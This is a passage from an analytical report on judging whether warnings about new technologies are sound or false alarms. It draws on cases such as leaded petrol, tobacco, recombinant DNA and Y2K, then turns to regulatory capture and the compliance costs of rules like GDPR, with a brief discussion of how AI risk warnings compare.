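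The two verdicts also had different standards of proof. A case counted as real if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, but as a false positive only if there was high confidence in the evidence of no harm, which is very hard to get. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". They use this to caution, fairly, against confusing a lack of evidence with safety. But such a high standard would also make false alarms hard to recognize with their method.

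The team published a response in the same issue as Cox's article, and Hansen and Tickner return to the subject in the 2013 chapter. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they included the full list so that others can try. They remain confident because they examined so many cases, but this does little to answer Cox, because a large sample cannot correct a criterion that biases every case in the same direction.

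If Cox is right that nobody had shown harm in many of the 28 cases classed as real risks, most of those cases should be counted as undecided, not as false alarms. That would widen the range of possible false-alarm rates.

### What share were false?

The range is already wide without any change to the team's verdicts:

| Cases included | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 accusations | 4 | 4.5% |
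| Only the real risks and the false positives (32 cases) | 4 | 12.5% |
| All 88, if every undecided case proved harmless | 36 | 41% |
| Real risks, false positives and undecided cases (64), if every undecided case proved harmless | 36 | 56% |

The last two rows are deliberately extreme. They assume that regulators acted in all 32 undecided cases and that none of the dangers was real. Some of those cases were dangerous. One was BSE, or mad cow disease, whose human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by the time the chapter came out. Other undecided cases have since come to look harmless.

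Evidence in such a case can build slowly, as it did for mobile phones. Hansen and Tickner had evidence up to about 2011. Most reviews had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but a few studies had reported slightly more brain tumours among people who had used phones for longer. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues completed a review of 63 studies of people for the World Health Organization. They concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of brain cancer, and found no increase among people who had used them for ten years or more.

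A second review for the same organization, by Meike Mevissen and colleagues in 2025, covered animal experiments and found strong evidence that radio waves had caused tumours in the brains and hearts of male rats. As the saccharin case showed, cancer in rats may mean little for people, so the human evidence is more relevant. After about thirty years of research, the fear now looks mostly unfounded. Even if everyone agreed that phones were safe, the case would enter the count only if a regulator had imposed some measure because of the suspected cancer risk.

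That rule excludes many episodes that people would call panics. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, based on only 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell anyway. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so this very harmful false alarm does not count as a false positive. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason, and the fear of radio thrillers would be too.

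Not all 11 unregulated alarms were false, though. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections in many of the women who used it.

A bigger problem is that the team's 88 cases are accusations of overreaction rather than cases drawn from a list of warnings. The 4.5 per cent is therefore a strict estimate of how often such accusations were justified. It can't show how likely a new warning is to be false, or support the chapter's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, since nobody had counted the missed warnings in the same way.

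Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected, and judged them with about thirty years of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 valid warnings and 13 false ones (about 42 per cent). His sample was better suited to this question because the earlier researcher was looking for controversies rather than mistakes, and Mazur did not require a regulator to have acted.

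But 31 cases is a small sample, and all of them became controversial enough for someone to write about. Mazur and Hansen's team would also disagree on some verdicts. Mazur's book is the source for including mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the 88 alleged false positives, but the team classified both as real risks.

### Leaded petrol

Hansen and Tickner suggest that false accusations of overreaction may be common partly because companies encourage them. They cite leaked documents and earlier research showing that some industries recruited respected scientists and media experts to dispute any suspected hazard, real or not. Such experts helped keep two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century on sale for decades.

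In October 1924, five men died and dozens more fell ill after working with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Standard Oil and General Motors had just founded a company, Ethyl, to sell the compound as a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would run on leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the industry, replied that factories could control the danger to their workers and that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

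Cumming appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio. The committee reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, but the government left most of the investigating to the industry.

For the next four decades, much of the major research on lead and health came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the makers of the additive helped to fund. Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with it, and concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that this reasoning was flawed, because everyone Kehoe had tested lived in a world already polluted with lead. Patterson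 estimated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996.

Kehoe's income did not make him wrong, but his mistake survived for forty years because hardly anyone without a stake in leaded petrol was doing the same research. Someone compiling a list of false alarms in 1930 could reasonably have included the warnings about leaded petrol, since an expert committee had looked into it and the public seemed fine.

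### Cigarettes

The cigarette makers had much less excuse. Studies published in 1950 had found that lung cancer patients were far more likely to be heavy smokers than other patients, and in late 1953 researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. The heads of the main American companies held the Plaza Hotel meeting that Kayser-Bril describes, and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton.

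In January 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful, and that they would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Their research committee did fund real scientists, but much of the work concerned cancer in general and could not settle whether cigarettes caused it. The companies could still point to the committee when asked what they were doing.

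Ten years later, in January 1964, the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies kept disputing the evidence for decades. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking and ordered them to publish corrections.

These two stories show that an industry can keep a sound warning in doubt for a long time, so disagreement among experts is weak evidence of a false alarm if the industry is paying some of them. The stories don't show how often this happens. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its 14 cases, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators took decisive action, but the agency had picked those cases as examples of late action.

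### Which warnings should AI be compared with?

Orben's cases and the Pessimists Archive suggest that new media mostly cause little of the harm people warn about. The European Environment Agency's first 14 cases suggest that warnings mostly prove right. In each list, the choice of cases largely determined the result. Mazur's 58 per cent falls between the two, but he stopped at 1971 and covered threats to health.

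Choosing between such lists can matter more than the evidence about AI itself. Suppose one person starts from media panics and puts the chance that a new warning is sound at 5 per cent, while another starts from industrial hazards and puts it at 90 per cent. Both then see the same evidence, which is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first person moves to about 14 per cent and the second to about 96 per cent, so they still strongly disagree.

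AI does not fit well on either list. Worries about teenagers and chatbots resemble the old ones about radio and comics, but fears of AI-assisted weapons and loss of control differ from both those worries and the fear of an industrial hazard. Asbestos and lead injured people through chemistry and biology that scientists could study in exposed workers. A weapon made with the help of AI would harm people because somebody intended it to. An AI system escaping human control has no victims to examine yet, and no earlier technology could make its own plans. A single success rate for "warnings about AI" would combine these different kinds of warning.

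Warnings of extinction are even harder to judge by their track record. No list of past warnings could include a correct prediction that humanity would die out, because nobody would be left to compile it. The recorded success rate would be zero whether the risk had been tiny or large, so humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that such warnings are false. It doesn't support any particular prediction of extinction either, and many people have predicted the end of the world for bad reasons.

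Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence before accepting a new warning, but they cannot justify assigning a low probability to every danger attributed to AI. No one has shown that those dangers resemble past false alarms more than they resemble the dangers of lead and tobacco, which were real.

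## How can a panic be told from a sound warning before the outcome is known?

Judgements about the warnings over leaded petrol and swine flu now draw on decades of evidence that nobody had when the warnings were new. The idea of a moral panic can't make up for the missing evidence, because applying it already assumes some estimate of the danger.

### What counts as an overreaction?

In 1972 and 1973 British newspapers ran many stories about "mugging", which they presented as a new crime. Stuart Hall and four colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that the reaction was a moral panic and that street robbery had not surged. In *Mugging as a moral panic* (1986), the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington accused them of confusing the rate at which crime was growing with the number of extra crimes. Suppose robberies rise from 100 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 210 in the next. The growth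 rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the number of extra robberies rises from 50 to 60.

Waddington also objected that Hall's team had no standard for judging whether a reaction was proportionate, and so couldn't tell a panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem. Better crime figures would only partly have helped because, as Garland (2008) points out in *On the concept of moral panic*, people react to what has happened, what they think might happen, and how wrong they think it is.

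The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that moral panic theory fits nuclear, chemical and environmental fears especially badly. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) summarizes his reasons. A moral panic has a recognizable villain, and powerful people usually start it. Alarm about a technological risk more often starts with campaigners and the public and is aimed at the powerful, and institutions blame one another. Experts contradict each other, and Ungar thought that nobody could show the fear to be exaggerated because the harm lies in the future. The alarm over AI mostly fits his description of a risk, except that some of the powerful people it is aimed at are also raising it.

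Another sociologist, Sean Hier, replied in 2003 that the two kinds of fear were merging. According to *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), Hier expected a society preoccupied with risk to have more moral panics rather than fewer. Cavanagh tested Ungar's distinction on British press coverage of the internet from 1995 to 2000 and found both patterns in the same stories. The newspapers cast the paedophile in the chatroom as the villain but also blamed internet providers and governments.

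Ungar was right that nobody can compare a forecast with an outcome that hasn't happened, but people can often check the reasons for the forecast. If an engineer says a reactor will leak next year because a valve is cracked, an inspector can look at the valve.

Cohen replied similarly to his critics in 2002, in a new introduction to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972). He imagined newspapers claiming that bogus asylum seekers were flooding the country when the true number was about 200 a year. Simple research could show that the claim was out of proportion. He wrote that forecasts were open to scrutiny too. He conceded that there is no common scale for fear, cruelty and moral offence, and that sociologists' politics affect which panics they choose to expose. He also thought that people underreact to some things, such as massacres in distant countries, and said he would like to encourage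 "something like moral panics" about them.

Cohen's asylum example is easy to check because officials can count asylum seekers. Goode, who also described the five marks of a moral panic, took a harder case in *moral panics and disproportionality* (2008). He examined the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 a New Jersey official called the drug a greater threat than the Vietnam War. In 1967 researchers claimed in a *Science* study that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

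Goode offers several clues that an ongoing alarm is a panic: atrocity stories turn out to be false, reporters present rare outcomes as typical, nobody looks for ordinary signs of the harm, politicians propose suspending constitutional rights, and people use words such as "epidemic" and "plague".

These clues help identify bad journalism but are less useful for showing that a danger is small, because a real epidemic also produces rumours, and people rightly call it an epidemic. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, a historian who had spent a decade arguing that various menaces were overblown when he set out to write a book debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet. He found that there was a great deal of it and that much of it was worse than he had imagined. The book he published in 2001 called for more public concern.

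### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

*Warnings* (2017), by former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and former diplomat R. P. Eddy, studies people who correctly predicted disasters and were ignored. Clarke and Eddy call these people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. They propose a "Cassandra Coefficient", a set of questions about the warning, the decision-makers who must react, the person giving the warning and the critics who reject it (The Washington Times, 2017).

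Some of the questions are useful. Clarke told an audience at MIT that people with a sound warning give their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong", according to MIT News. Many of the other questions help to explain why people ignored a warning, but not whether it was true. A decision-maker may reject a warning because nothing like it has happened before or because it sounds outlandish, but both are also true of many false warnings.

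Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), written by a professional stock picker, applied the coefficient to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own cases. He scored the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low. He concluded that the method would have led him to give the warnings a fairly low priority, even though Madoff turned out to be running one of the largest frauds in history. Another weakness of the method is that someone else might score the same case differently.

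The reviewer's better objection concerns someone who predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Thousands of equally competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and the reviewer ignores most of them because their good warnings look so much like their bad ones. Clarke and Eddy chose mostly people who had been right. They list an off-putting personality as a typical trait, but to learn whether it helps identify sound warnings, they would also have had to count the off-putting people who were wrong.

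In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an essay for his old university's magazine, Clarke proposed a small group of officials from every cabinet agency to spot expert warnings that others had missed. The reviewer thought such an office would be cheap enough to be worth trying. It would still need a way to choose among the warnings.

### Six tests

Readers can ask the six questions below before anyone knows the outcome. The two about evidence and expertise come from Clarke and Eddy, and the one about past predictions comes from research on forecasting. The other three are this report's synthesis, as is the choice of these six.

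1. Does the warning describe a causal mechanism? It should set out the steps that lead from the technology to the harm, so that others can check each step separately, as chemists could with the gases called CFCs and the ozone layer. Epidemiologists have long asked something similar. But Austin Bradford Hill, who helped to link smoking with lung cancer, cautioned in 1965 that what seems plausible depends on what scientists know at the time.
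2. Could the evidence have come out otherwise? A test counts for little if it would have given the same result had the danger been imaginary. Wertham's observation that delinquent children read comics fails here, since nearly all children read them.
3. Do the people giving the warning know the technology? They also need to know about the harm. A radio engineer in 1935 had no special knowledge of children's sleep, and a paediatrician may know little about software. Credentials are only a modest help, since Kehoe was a leading expert on lead.
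4. What do the experts disagree about? They may dispute whether a danger exists at all, or only how large it is and how soon it will come. It also matters whether they have looked at the same evidence and who pays them. Clarke and Eddy treat a mistaken consensus as one reason why people ignore good warnings, so a lone dissenter doesn't fail this test automatically.
5. Have their earlier predictions come true? The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts and reported in 2005 that many did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines on that scale did not come, which was a reason to discount his next forecast. For a danger that lies far off, the only predictions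 to check may be about the steps that lead to it.
6. Is the remedy in proportion to the risk? This depends on the probability of the harm, its size, what the remedy costs and whether people can undo it later. Storing the swine flu vaccine until the danger was clearer would have been easier to reverse than giving it to 40 million people.

The question about the remedy helps a government decide what to do, but it doesn't help establish whether the danger is real. A warning can pass the other five and still be wrong, because a careful expert can reason well from incomplete evidence. Failing them is also weaker evidence against a warning than it may seem. Early warnings often fail only because nobody has done the research yet, and Henderson's warning about exhaust fumes would have failed for that reason in 1925.

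### What is a motive worth?

None of the six questions asks who profits. A motive affects how much weight a warning carries when people have to take somebody's word for it, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. Take a danger that seems to have a 10 per cent chance of being real, so the odds are 1 to 9. A company that would gain from the alarm says the danger is real. Suppose it would say so with probability 0.9 if that were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false:

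(1 ÷ 9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1 ÷ 6, or about 14 per cent

Now suppose that the warning comes from somebody who will lose money or a career by giving it. Such a person might stay silent even if the danger were real, so the first probability is only 0.5. But hardly anyone would pay that price for a danger they did not believe in, so the second is 0.05:

(1 ÷ 9) × (0.5 ÷ 0.05) = 10 ÷ 9, or about 53 per cent

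The same figures also show what silence would mean:

| Position of the speaker | Chance of danger before | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 10% | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 10% | 53% | 6% |

The numbers are invented, but similar ones would show the same pattern. As a company's motive to warn gets stronger, the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1, and the result approaches the original 10 per cent. Statisticians often measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of this ratio. In base 10, it is 1 for the costly warning, about 0.18 for the profitable one, and zero for a company that would warn regardless. The weight falls below zero, making the warning evidence of safety, only if firms with dangerous products usually keep quiet, as the cigarette makers did.

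The bottom right cell of the table is less obvious. If people who profit from alarm have looked for a danger and say nothing, their silence is better evidence of safety than the silence of people who would be punished for speaking.

Warnings from several companies are hardly better evidence than a warning from one if they would all warn for the same reason. If five companies gave the profitable warning and each had reached its view independently, the ratio would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the chance of danger would rise to about 46 per cent. If they shared a motive, the ratio would stay close to 1.5.

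The 0.05 is also easy to get wrong. People who give up money to warn about something have usually shown that they are sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken, and some errors are common within a profession. If one person in five would make the sacrifice over a false danger, the 0.05 becomes 0.2 and the result falls from 53 per cent to 22.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, a group of biologists issued a warning that went against their own interest. Researchers had just learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after a colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes among people.

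In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that the risk was potential and that few experiments had measured it, but researchers generally complied with the request.

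About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

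The warning did well on three of the six tests. It described a mechanism, it came from people who had helped to invent the technique, and its remedy was narrow, temporary and not very burdensome. But it had very little evidence and, because the technology was new, no track record. Experts also disagreed. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but argued at Asilomar that the restrictions should end. Others, such as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, thought the eventual rules were too weak.

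The evidence over the next few years was mostly reassuring. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that scientists could not accidentally turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which they had kept since the 1920s, into an epidemic germ. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health then tested a deliberately risky case by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little beyond ordinary laboratory care.

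Nothing went wrong after the rules were relaxed and thousands of laboratories took up the technique. Safe laboratories can't easily explain that, though they might explain why nothing went wrong in 1976. The fear of ordinary recombinant DNA work was therefore largely a false alarm, even though it came from people who knew the technique and could describe how the harm might happen. Some of the wider worry looks better founded. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to the mousepox virus and unintentionally made it deadly even to many vaccinated mice.

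Berg and his colleagues delayed their own research and risked attracting regulators who might delay it further. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments, and did not let them resume until early 1977. But some historians have argued that by acting first, the scientists kept control of most of the decisions and kept Congress out. If so, the warning hurt their interests less than it seemed to, and the 0.05 in the example would be too low for this case.

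### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age, a debt or the date of a repair. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, described the problem in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000", and made a career of lecturing about it. By the end of the decade, others were predicting power cuts, bank failures and social collapse.

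De Jager profited from the alarm, but engineers could test his warning themselves by setting a computer's clock forward. Some failures also came early. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. The experts agreed that the fault existed but disagreed about how far its effects would spread, especially through chips built into machinery. De Jager changed his forecast as the repairs progressed, saying in 1999 that the industry had avoided the worst. He spent that New Year's Eve on an aeroplane.

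The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K computer bug. Very little went wrong when the date changed, and people have argued ever since about whether the money prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. The outcome in America cannot settle this, because little would have gone wrong in either case.

Countries that spent little on preparing for Y2K provide a better check. In the autumn of 1999 the US State Department was worried enough about power and heating in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to let embassy staff leave for the New Year, but nothing serious happened there. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that Italy, South Korea and many small businesses had also prepared late or lightly and had few problems.

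Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that computers left mostly unrepaired would have failed on a large scale. In a country that did the repairs, the probability of a quiet night is perhaps 0.9 if they would have failed and 0.95 if they wouldn't, so a quiet night lowers the chance only from 50 to 49 per cent. In a country that did few repairs, the probability of a quiet night might be 0.3 if they would have failed and still 0.95 if they wouldn't, so a quiet night lowers the chance to 24 per cent.

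Defenders of the spending reply that Russia relied less on computers than America did, and that countries which started late could use software already corrected elsewhere. Both points are fair, though the first hardly applies to Italy or South Korea. If such differences would have kept the poorly prepared countries free of serious trouble six times out of ten anyway, the chance falls to 39 per cent rather than 24. The comparison is then weaker evidence against the predictions of general breakdown, but it is still evidence against them.

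Quiggin thought that many organizations could have waited for minor programs to fail and then fixed them. That was reasonable for a payroll or a stock list, but it was not a reason to leave important systems unrepaired. In January 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield that helped to screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome began to miscalculate their ages, and nobody understood the problem until May. More than 150 women received the wrong result, and for some of them it was by then too late to make a decision about their pregnancies.

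## How can regulation come to serve the firms it regulates?

Peter de Jager made money from the year 2000 problem by giving lectures, which required no new law. Critics of the AI companies argue that those companies would profit through protective regulation. Economists have explained fairly well why a company might want such regulation, but it is much harder to show that a particular company got it.

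### Why a small group can beat a large one

The best-known explanation comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He started from the fact that governments, unlike companies, can force people to do things. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (as butter producers wanted to do with margarine) or fix prices.

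He thought most industries would rather keep out competitors than take cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but that subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share.

Voters put up with such a bad bargain because each of them loses little. The $5 billion loss came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, and few people would study oil policy to save $25. If a hundred companies had shared a gain of $2.5 billion, each would have had $25 million a year at stake and could easily have paid for lobbyists. Voters also have to choose one representative to decide hundreds of questions, so they can't vote on the oil quota separately. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten organized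 enemies, while the voters who benefit barely notice.

ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organize more easily than large ones. The R Street Institute adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered a market are especially poorly represented. A barrier to entry may do the most harm to companies that don't exist yet and so have no lobbyists.

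Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation. Part of that pattern can be explained without political influence, since better roads can bear heavier trucks.

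His second test, which examined when states began to license eleven occupations, was less successful. He acknowledged that the results were not robust, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. This was weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary listed overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

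Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has defended a milder version. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Large drug companies, for example, can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones can. He also says that the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank Act led many smaller banks to leave the market. This explains how the law could have driven out small banks, which Andreessen's account did not, but it doesn't show how many of them would have closed anyway.

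### Why the bootleggers need the Baptists

Stigler's theory leaves a puzzle, because politicians rarely say they are passing a law to enrich an industry. Bruce Yandle began to see an answer in 1976, when he joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He had expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew a good deal, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

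Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, whereas Andreessen used the national ban on alcohol. Sunday closing gave bootleggers one day a week without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) adds that the bootleggers supplied money and could rely on the Baptists to make sure the law was enforced.

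The two groups want different things from the law, and this shows in its details. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but not an effective ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which in effect made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because new stations could no longer avoid scrubbers by buying cleaner coal from the west. The owners of existing power stations also gained, because new competitors had to meet a stricter standard.

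Hansen and his colleagues found that some supposed false alarms were real risks, including acid rain, which sulphur from power stations helps to cause. The Baptists in this case were therefore right about the danger, though they backed a needlessly expensive remedy that suited the eastern coal industry.

Yandle's theory can also make people see bootleggers too easily. One of his examples is the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which profited when the government restricted logging in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. The company had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and timber prices soared. Its profit in one quarter was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. Yandle gives no evidence that Weyerhaeuser had lobbied for the restrictions, so his account shows only that the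 company benefited from them.

### How a rule can cost its supporters money and still pay

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the company may never recover the money. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if no rival goes out of business, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the large company can then charge more. One of their examples was a compulsory product standard that excludes competitors and costs the large company almost nothing.

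Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. When the rule doesn't affect demand for the product, their condition comes to this:

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in dominant firm's average cost > 1 + (elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of rivals' supply) ÷ (1 − dominant firm's market share)

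Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to price. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 0.5 per cent. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and the rivals' supply has an elasticity of 1. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, so the dominant firm profits from the rule if it adds more than $2.25 to a rival's marginal cost for every dollar it adds to the dominant firm's average cost. If customers can more easily do without the product, so that demand has an elasticity of 2, the figure rises to 6 and the firm has much less reason to want the rule.

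An annual audit or safety report is mostly a fixed cost, one that stays the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so rivals that stay in business have little reason to raise their prices. Fixed costs help the dominant firm mainly by driving some rivals out and discouraging new ones from entering the market.

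### Who bears a cost of $10 million?

Suppose a rule costs every company $10 million a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if lawmakers exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | 0 |
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |

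Without the exemption, the rule would almost certainly ruin the smallest company and barely affect the largest. The exemption reverses the advantage, because the largest company pays and the smallest does not. Amodei was relying on this effect when he said that Anthropic had waited to back SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs. Other AI laws also have thresholds, based on revenue or on the computation used to train a model.

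The exemption creates a new problem for companies close to the threshold. Suppose a company keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit before paying to comply with the rule. With revenue of $490 million, it makes $49 million. If it grows to $510 million, it makes $51 million, pays $10 million to comply and is left with $41 million. It needs revenue of $590 million to make $49 million again. Its owners might decide to stay small or sell to a larger company, and either choice would protect the largest firms from the rivals most likely to catch up with them.

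Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties. If the cost rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in revenue to the full $10 million at $1 billion, it would take 2 cents of each extra dollar, and the company would still profit from growing.

Real rules seldom cost every company the same. A company with more products usually has more to test, so if the rule cost the largest firm $100 million, its share would be 1 per cent rather than 0.1. Governments also sometimes favour small companies. Stigler reported that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. He thought small firms generally had more influence in politics than in an unregulated market.

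### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is one of the best-studied examples of a rule that burdened small companies more than large ones. It restricts how companies can use personal data and applies to start-ups as well as to Google, with only limited relief for small businesses.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They tracked which of these vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. A week after it did, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones, and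 market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google's and Facebook's market shares grew, mostly at the expense of smaller companies that also handled personal data.

By the end of 2018, websites were using about as many vendors as before and overall market concentration had fallen back, though the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The researchers measured market share by how many websites used a vendor, not by its revenue, so the 17 per cent does not show how much money moved to the big companies.

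Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the value they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

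The fall in new apps may be more serious than the disappearances, since app stores contain many apps that hardly anyone uses. Nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts probably prevents some successes. But the store was open to users across the world, so it was hard to find a comparable group of apps that the law did not affect. The data also end in 2019, too early to show whether the number of new apps later recovered. And some of the lost apps may have depended on uses of personal data that the law was meant to stop, in which case their disappearance was partly an intended effect.

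In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws aimed at new technologies tend to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, because those companies are organized and the people who bear the cost are not. The vendor study fits his prediction about who gains. It fits his explanation less well, because American technology companies seem to have gained an advantage, at least for a while, from the GDPR, which they had lobbied hard to weaken while the EU was drafting it.

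### Toys

In 2007 Mattel, the American maker of Barbie dolls, recalled about two million toys because their paint might contain too much lead. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which lowered the limits for lead and made manufacturers send children's products to outside laboratories for testing. Consumer groups had campaigned for the law, and almost every member of Congress voted for it.

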